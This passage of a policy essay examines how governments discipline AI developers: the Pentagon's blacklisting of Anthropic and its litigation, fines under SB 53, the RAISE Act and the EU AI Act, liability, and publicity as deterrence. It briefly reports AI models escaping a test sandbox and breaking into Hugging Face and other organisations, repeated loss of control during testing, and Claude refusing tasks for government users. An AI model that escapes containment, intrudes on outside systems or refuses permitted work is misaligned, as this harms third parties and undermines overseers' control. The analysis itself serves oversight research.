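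An AI developer would find it harder to move than a firm whose main asset is experienced former soldiers, because it needs data centres, electricity and advanced chips. Washington can also treat a model itself as a controlled export, as it did in June 2026. But a developer can keep a product out of a strict jurisdiction without moving. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld new Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

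Lindsay Cohn's *It Wasn't in My Contract* (2011) examines civilian control over contractors. A soldier has to obey even in circumstances that nobody anticipated, while a contractor only has to do what the contract specifies. If a road becomes more dangerous than the contract assumed, a haulage firm can ask for more money or turn back, and the two sides will probably negotiate a settlement. Congress narrowed this difference in 2006 by extending military law to contractors who accompany American forces in the field, but prosecutors have hardly ever used this power.

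A contract is also a poor tool for securing quality that no judge could verify, such as whether guards stayed alert all night. Matthias Fahn and Tahmina Hadjer (2015), in *Optimal contracting with private military and security companies*, therefore model the state and the firm as partners in a repeated relationship, where the prospect of future business can enforce what a court cannot. In the simplest models of this kind, the firm does the job properly as long as:

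**one-time gain from cutting corners < d × r ÷ (1 − d)**

Here r is the yearly profit the firm makes from government work beyond what it could earn elsewhere, and d is what a dollar received next year is worth to the firm today. The right-hand side is what the firm would lose if the government found out and never hired it again.

Suppose cutting corners saves a firm $10 million once, government work earns it $2 million a year more than other work (r), and d is 0.9. The future government business is worth 0.9 × 2 ÷ 0.1 = $18 million, so the firm does the job properly. Now suppose private clients appear whose work earns only $1 million a year less than the government's. The future government business is then worth $9 million, and the firm cuts corners under the same contract.

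Income from businesses and consumers around the world similarly weakens the government's control over an AI developer. Officials can regain some control by threatening that income, as the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic in 2026.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The usage policy for the department's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's standard commercial terms restricted. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

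In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's own AI platform, and the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. The negotiators kept trading drafts by email, in a tone the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described as respectful, while both sides argued their case in public.

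Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential.

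Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

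Hegseth's order put far more of Anthropic's income at risk than the Pentagon was paying. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, while the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns.

The government needed the company too. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to deploy the model. The administration was still divided in September. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior official had reaffirmed the Pentagon's blacklist after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

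### Two lawsuits, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that the designation rested on two statutes, and that the company challenged one before a trial judge in San Francisco and the other before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a military conflict. A penalty deters much less if a court suspends it at once than if it stays in force for months during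 the case.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it, and that the department tested each new model before use. Officials had given Anthropic no chance to correct this mistake before they acted.

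On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The statute at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company's motives made no difference, because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. Nor did it matter that Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, because it still trained every new one.

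The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but the courts disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that the department had kept giving Anthropic business even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Lin noted that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Michael's memorandum also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

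Both accounts are plausible because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. The evidence favours Lin's account of the broadest measures, because a company's refusal of a Pentagon contract term does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude or why a defence supplier could not use it for unrelated work. The refusal is enough to explain why the department excluded Claude from its own systems, which was the only exclusion the D.C. Circuit was considering.

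Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to target hostile or deceptive acts, not a supplier that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Henderson's warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. The National Law Review points out that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial features, such as a software firm's ability to push updates to its customers.

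On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. The court does not appear to have decided by early December 2026.

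For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Under Lin's judgment, the main agencies that had cut off Anthropic cannot enforce the government-wide ban. The judgment also sets aside the wider boycott. The exclusion may still reach further than the law requires. The National Law Review notes that contractors cannot easily tell whether the rule covers, say, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and that some may drop Anthropic's products altogether.

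### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's argument resembles Feaver's about the right to be wrong. Hegseth argued that voters choose the president, the law limits what the armed forces may do, and a supplier has no authority to add further limits. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize a "veto power" over military operations. As evidence, Michael cited a December 2025 meeting in which he said the company's leaders had told the department to call them in real time for an exception to a red line, which no commander would want to do in the middle of a battle.

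The Pentagon's supporters also stress predictability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit's majority, citing tasks Claude had refused to do for government users, worried that a defence system built on Claude might fail to engage when needed. The incident in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

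Anthropic told the department that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. CEPA gives the example of a National Security Agency linguist who understands every Arabic dialect. Such a person would be so rare that the agency would save them for the most important targets. An AI system that does the same work at almost no extra cost removes that limit, even though the law is unchanged.

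The argument about reliability is expert advice, which officials can check by testing the model. If they still disagree, the decision is theirs. The argument about surveillance is mostly a judgement about what a democracy should permit, and a company has no better claim to make that judgement than any other group of citizens. But Hegseth's limit of "all lawful uses" is reassuring only if legislators have considered the uses in question, and Congress, rather than the Pentagon, could settle the matter.

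"Veto" is also too strong a word for what Anthropic could do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth had said it had many to choose from. When one of several suppliers sets a limit, the government loses a product. The limit would come much closer to a veto if every capable developer imposed it, or if only one developer could do the work.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI describes a company's role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. If those clauses are as binding as they sound, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI close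 to those it punished Anthropic for keeping. That would suggest the quarrel was largely about how publicly Anthropic had resisted. But the clauses may be weaker than they sound. In an internal memorandum that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

### When the company wants fewer restrictions

In this dispute, the company wanted more restrictions than the government did, which reverses the usual preference gap. The case therefore gives no evidence on whether a developer would hide a bad test result to release a model sooner, or whether a fine would stop it. Anthropic also was not shirking in Feaver's sense when it declined the new term, because its existing terms already contained the two limits and it openly refused to change them.

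The dispute mainly illustrates what a determined company can do against any overseer. Unlike an army, Anthropic had other customers, so it could turn down its largest known government customer and, at least while the injunction held, suffer little for it. The National Law Review reports that the D.C. Circuit was sceptical of Anthropic's claim of reputational harm because the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

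A developer would find it harder to refuse a safety rule than a contract. Anthropic could reject the Pentagon's terms and keep selling to everyone else, but a rule about releasing models applies to every sale in the country. A developer that objected to the rule would have to comply, stay out of the market, break the law or sue.

A developer that sued could use many of the arguments Anthropic did. Lin faulted the government for acting before making the findings the statute required, for giving no notice, and for a record that did not support its fears. An official who blocked a model's release that way, on a suspicion the developer could easily have disproved, might lose for the same reasons. The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that officials do better when the statute is broad and they can give an urgent security reason. Legislators could write a broad statute for AI releases, but it would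 also give a hostile or careless official the power that worried Henderson.

Much would depend on whether the company could sell its model while the case ran. If a developer may sell until a court upholds an order against it, it earns revenue throughout the litigation, and even a weak lawsuit may be worth filing. If it needs permission before selling, the delay costs it money and gives it a reason to settle.

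Lin treated the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts as evidence that the two officials meant to punish speech, while the D.C. Circuit's majority gave the insults little weight. An overseer who wants a penalty to survive review by either kind of judge would do better to write only about the company's conduct.

Punishing an open refusal this severely may also discourage other companies from refusing openly. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate. A developer that expects to be ruined for refusing has more reason to agree and then quietly do less than it promised, which officials are far less likely to notice.

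## When fines, liability and publicity make compliance pay

A developer that agrees to a rule and then quietly does less saves time or money, and an overseer can respond by making it lose more than it saved. The economist Gary Becker set out this logic in a 1968 article on crime, which assumed that offenders compare what they stand to gain from breaking a law with what they expect to lose. The assumption is doubtful for impulsive crimes such as bar fights, but it is fairly accurate for a company deciding whether to release a product early, since companies employ people to make such comparisons.

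### The deterrence condition

Feaver's inequality for officers is a version of Becker's. For a company it needs another term, because a company that breaks a rule can lose customers, staff and investors even if no authority ever punishes it. The company complies as long as:

**gain from breaking the rule < p × F + q × R**

Here F is the fine, and p is the chance of having to pay it, which combines the chances of detection and punishment in Feaver's model. R is the value of the business the company would lose if the violation became public, and q is the chance that it becomes public. A journalist can expose a violation that no prosecutor pursues, so q may be much higher than p.

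Becker pointed out that a state has to hire inspectors and prosecutors to raise the probability of a fine, but can raise the size of the fine almost for free. A 50 per cent chance of a $20 million fine and a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine both have an expected cost of $10 million, but the second needs far fewer inspectors.

Governments seldom set ruinous fines. A judge who has to choose between a ruinous fine and no fine for a modest offence may choose none, so raising the fine can lower the chance that a company is fined at all. Fines also need to be larger for worse offences. If the fine for filing a report late were as large as the fine for releasing a dangerous model, a company that had already missed the deadline would lose nothing more by releasing the model.

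### The fines in three laws

California's frontier safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its fines apply only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. A developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own safety framework.

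The last of these matters most for deployment decisions. SB 53 requires each company to write and follow its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company can rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Larger fines could even weaken the frameworks by leading companies to promise less.

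SB 53 also leaves open how to count violations. If a company skips a test that its framework requires and then sells the model for a month, a court might find one violation or one for each day.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same grounds for a fine and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. Here too, only the attorney general can sue under the act, and injured people gain no new right to sue. Legislators cut the maximums from $10 million and $30 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

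The EU's maximum fine is far larger because it rises with the company's turnover. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to comply with a measure such as an order to withdraw a model.

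The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before deciding on a fine. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so appealing is a risk for a company with a weak case.

### What a month's head start is worth

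A firm with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, roughly the scale of a leading AI developer in late 2026, takes in about $185 million a day. If a rule requires 30 more days of testing, and we assume that releasing the model now would add 5 per cent to the firm's revenue over those days, the gain from breaking the rule is 30 × $185 million × 0.05, or about $277 million. The table compares this gain with four possible losses, each taken alone.

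| Loss | Amount | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | Up to $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | Up to $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $68 billion in yearly revenue | Up to about $2 billion | About 14% |
| 1% off the share price of a company worth $1.75 trillion | $17.5 billion | About 1.6% |

The firm earns about $1 million every eight minutes. California would have to prove 278 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each to cancel the gain.

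The 14 per cent chance of a fine needed to deter the firm in the EU looks achievable, but it depends on the assumptions. The firm gains less than its extra revenue, because it has to pay for the computing that serves its new customers. If half the extra revenue is profit, the required chance falls to about 7 per cent. But if the new customers stay for a year, the extra 5 per cent of revenue comes to $3.4 billion, and even a certain fine of $2 billion would not deter the firm unless at least 40 per cent of that revenue went on costs.

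Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. A fine of 0.5 per cent of turnover would be $340 million, which would deter a company from pursuing a gain of $277 million only if the chance of paying the fine exceeded about 82 per cent.

Growth also matters, because the cap is based on the preceding year's turnover. If the firm's revenue that year was only $20 billion, the most it could pay is $600 million, and the required chance rises to 46 per cent. In EU competition cases, the relevant year is the one before the decision, not the one before the offence. If the courts read Article 101 the same way, a slow investigation of a fast-growing company would raise the cap.

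The fall in share price is by far the largest figure in the table, but it is a loss to shareholders, including executives who hold stock, and not a fine the company pays. Shareholders may recover the loss within weeks. Share prices fall because investors expect the company to earn less after fines, lawsuits and lost customers, so adding the fall to those losses would count them twice. Investors might also welcome an early release.

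Research on other industries suggests that how much a company loses through damaged reputation depends on whom it harmed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found in 2008 that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. These companies had deceived their investors and trading partners, who could take their business elsewhere. Polluters mostly harm people who are not their customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in 2005 that companies breaking environmental rules lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, which suggests they lost little through damaged reputation.

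AI developers can harm their customers or third parties. A developer whose chatbot gives a paying business false information may lose that customer. A model that helps a stranger attack a hospital does not directly harm the developer's customers, so the developer's concern for its reputation probably protects the hospital less than it protects customers. Publicity after a disaster can still do severe damage. Johnson (2017), in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, cites research showing that BP's margins and sales fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill.

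### Why companies often obey small fines

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington noticed that American companies often obey rules that, by the arithmetic above, they should ignore. Pollution inspectors rarely visited factories, did not fine most of the violators they found, and imposed only small fines on the rest, yet firms seemed to comply most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox.

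Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat firms differently according to their record. Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 a year, the largest possible fine is 15, and inspectors visit half of all firms each year. The expected fine is 7.5, so the firm breaks the rule. Now suppose the regulator concentrates its inspections on a watch list of past offenders, takes a firm off the list once it passes an inspection, and mostly ignores everyone else. Leaving the list is worth, say, 8 to a firm because it can relax afterwards. A listed firm that complies has an even chance of leaving, worth 4, which reduces its net cost of compliance to 6. That is less than the expected fine of 7.5, so the firm complies, although neither the fine nor the number of visits has changed.

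Watching firms more closely once they have been caught cheating gives a regulator more deterrence from the same small fine, but only among firms on the watch list. Other firms may well cheat until they are caught and added to it. That may be tolerable with thousands of factories that each do a little damage, but it is a poor plan for five AI developers if one early release could cause a catastrophe. With so few companies, though, a regulator can watch all of them closely.

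The threat behind the list also has to be real. Johnson's draft describes a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency by the economists Shimshack and Ward, which found that inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. They concluded that a fine builds the regulator's reputation with companies it has not visited. Part of the paradox may also be an illusion, since regulators often learn about compliance from the companies' own reports.

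The European Commission has something like Harrington's ladder. Mondaq reports that in August the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. A company that cooperates informally avoids a formal request and the risk of a fine for answering it misleadingly. In contrast, California's attorney general has only the $1 million fine under SB 53 and must use other laws to seek anything more severe.

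### Enforcement up to December 2026

No authority appears to have fined a developer under any of the three laws by early December 2026. New York could not have, because its act was not yet in force.

In February, a watchdog group made the earliest public accusation under SB 53. It said OpenAI had broken its safety commitments by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex a few days earlier, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's own framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general has not publicly brought a case over the release.

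In July a much more serious incident exposed a gap in SB 53. During an internal test of hacking ability, with safety filters switched off, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident to the state, because nobody was killed or injured, the damage was not catastrophic, and the law makes an exception for certain safety evaluations. The state therefore could not fine OpenAI for failing to report it.

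California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older and broader laws. He argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or use of property, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its precautions. SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies intact. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits from them. The state also wants financial penalties, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

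The penalties could far exceed SB 53's, even though the Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, because courts can count each misleading message to the public separately. A California appeals court in 2022 upheld about $302 million in penalties on that basis against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Nobody yet knows how a judge would count violations by an AI developer, or whether Bonta will win.

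Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its systems at least 80 times during testing and has obstructed the state's inquiries. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company answered subpoenas largely with public information and "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected, and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

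In August, Alabama's Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over the same incident. Florida had sued the company in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, asking for up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. Florida also named Altman as a defendant, so a penalty could fall on a manager as well as the shareholders.

In October, the European Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations during tests. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The outcome may depend largely on whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests. KultureGeek notes that providers of the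 riskiest models must still assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

The Commission has shown in other areas that it will fine large American companies. It fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, over matters such as advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. But such fines can have political consequences. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

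Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Harrington's model and the Environmental Protection Agency study both support this view. Developers are now estimating p, and they have little reason to set it at 14 per cent if the regulator has never fined anyone.

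### Liability when no regulator is watching

A fine requires an official to discover a violation and decide to act. Liability law relies instead on victims, who usually know they have been harmed and have a reason to sue because they may win damages. The company also has to consider dangers that only its own staff know about, because it may have to pay for an accident that no official foresaw.

American courts use two main standards of liability. Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed testing this by asking whether the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was.

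The two standards give different incentives in the earlier invented example, where a month of testing costs $50 million and halves a 1 per cent chance of a $20 billion accident. A developer that skips the test fails Hand's standard, because the test costs less than the $100 million of expected damage it prevents.

Under strict liability, a company that expected to pay for all the damage would face an expected bill of $200 million without the test and $100 million with it, so it would wait. It would still wait if it expected to pay for only part of the damage, as long as that part was more than half. Under negligence, a company that ran the test would owe nothing after an accident, so testing would save it the whole $200 million. It would then wait as long as it expected to pay for more than a quarter of the damage.

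Negligence liability therefore deters more strongly here, but it depends on a judge or jury being able to tell which tests a careful developer would have run. That is hard when the technology is new and the industry has no settled practice. A developer's published safety framework may help plaintiffs show that the company ignored a precaution it had considered necessary.

Plaintiffs are suing AI developers under both strict liability and negligence. A June 2026 suit against OpenAI, reproduced in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges both for defective design and for failure to warn users. In an earlier case, relatives of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old user, blamed ChatGPT for his mental illness and suicide. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) calls such claims novel and advises developers to watch how courts treat them. People have also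 filed more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

These cases mostly concern people who talked to a chatbot or were harmed by someone who did, and the company has a record of the conversation. Victims of a cyberattack have a harder time tracing it to a developer. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might never have learned whom to sue. If a criminal uses an openly downloadable model, even its developer may not know.

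Liability also deters less once the harm exceeds what a company can pay. If a developer could raise at most $100 billion, liability gives it the same reason to prevent a $100 billion accident as a $2 trillion one, although the larger accident is twenty times worse. The risks that worry governments most, such as an engineered pandemic, involve harm beyond that limit. For those risks, a rule that applies before release has an advantage over damages awarded afterwards.

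### Publicity as a penalty

The best evidence that publicity deters companies comes from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, can visit very few of them. According to Johnson's draft, OSHA and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1 per cent of the 8 million workplaces under their rules.

In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Some regions had already used cutoffs. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and its press release criticised the plant's commitment to protecting workers. *The Gainesville Times* ran the story the same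 day.

A plant with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger penalty. Employers had no obvious way to stay just below the cutoffs, because OSHA did not announce them. The economist Matthew Johnson used this natural experiment to compare workplaces near plants on either side of the cutoff, in a regression discontinuity design. The comparison measures how publicity affects a company's neighbours, most of which OSHA had not named.

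After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres had 1.7 fewer violations on average, a fall of 73 per cent. By comparison, an inspection typically cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 per cent at most, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect of the press release reached as far as 50 kilometres. Johnson (2022) later calculated that the average improvement across that area was about three quarters of what OSHA would have achieved by inspecting every workplace.

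Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the final version of the study, estimates that one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections. The estimate in the 2017 draft was at least 40, so the figure depends heavily on the method of calculation. Serious accidents also became rarer near the publicised plants, which suggests that employers made work safer instead of just hiding violations better.

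The improvement occurred only where labour unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers feared their workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. OSHA's federal fines are the same where unions are weak, so the press releases probably did not work mainly by reminding managers of those fines.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but the best of them are scarce and can easily find another job, so they have some of the bargaining power that made OSHA's press releases effective. A factory worker who reads about a missing guardrail wants one for personal protection, but a skipped test mostly puts AI researchers in no more danger than anyone else, and they may own shares that rise with an early release. Pressure from staff would therefore have to come from those who care about harm to others.

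Publicity from a regulator also adds less in this industry. Many of the employers Johnson studied probably knew little about OSHA until they saw a story about a nearby plant. The leading AI developers follow each other closely, and the Hugging Face incident made headlines around the world without a regulator's help. Publicity would add most for failures that outsiders cannot see, such as a test that the company cut short. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals. California has therefore given up OSHA's method for most of what it learns from these reports, though a lawsuit by the attorney general is still public.

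Bad publicity hurts a company most when its customers can switch to a competitor with a better record. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models escaped from tests, and KQED points out that other developers' silence does not show that they had no such incidents. If customers conclude that all developers are much the same, bad publicity about one does it little damage. Ratings have not stopped companies from weakening their safety commitments, either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

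There are too few AI developers to repeat Johnson's experiment on them. His estimate also comes from violations that OSHA inspectors found, whereas much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the companies. Shaming a company for what it has disclosed gives it a reason to disclose less. If admitting an incident would cost a developer $100 million in lawsuits and lost business, and the incident has a 50% chance of coming out anyway, a developer that keeps quiet expects to lose $50 million plus half of any fine for concealment. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to make disclosure cheaper, and the maximum under SB 53 for failing to report is $1 million.

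## How overseers find out what a developer is doing

A fine for hiding an incident deters a company only if the company expects officials to find out. Officials can look for incidents themselves or rely on others to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a political science paper on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, calls these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress reads documents, commissions studies, makes field visits and holds hearings, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. With fire alarms, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch an agency and complain about it.

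A complaint costs the overseer almost nothing to receive, because the person making it has already found out what happened. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 workshops, 20 of them are breaking a rule, and checking one workshop costs $10,000. Inspecting them all costs $10 million and finds all 20 violations. If the regulator instead checks only the workshops it receives complaints about, and 15 out of 100 complaints are justified, it spends $1 million and finds 15. Inspecting every workshop therefore costs an extra $9 million to find five more violations, or $1.8 million each. That is a waste if a missed violation does $50,000 of damage, but worthwhile if it could poison a city's water.

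Routine inspections suit AI developers better than they suit workshops. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so overseers can afford to inspect all of them. Outsiders see little of what happens before release, so few people can report a problem, and a report made after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

People who raise alarms also have interests of their own. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare the problem to grading, where students complain about marks that are too low but never about marks that are too high. Similarly, AI developers' customers complain when a model refuses a harmless request, but someone who gets dangerous help from it has no reason to report it. Alarms can also lose their effect if they come too often. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeals courts in which the higher court eventually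 ignores a judge who dissents over every small deviation.

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) also counts an agency's own reports as fire alarms. The agency knows the most about its conduct but may be the least willing to describe it. Overseers can still learn from an interested party if they know what it would gain by lying. Lupia and McCubbins argue that if overseers cannot tell helpful conduct from harmful conduct, delegating a decision is the same as giving it up.

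### Testing by the US government

The closest thing to routine inspection in American AI oversight is testing by the Commerce Department's small AI office, known until recently as CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the office in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

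Developers often give testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can measure what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and its refusals would hide that ability from testers. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need the version that customers will use.

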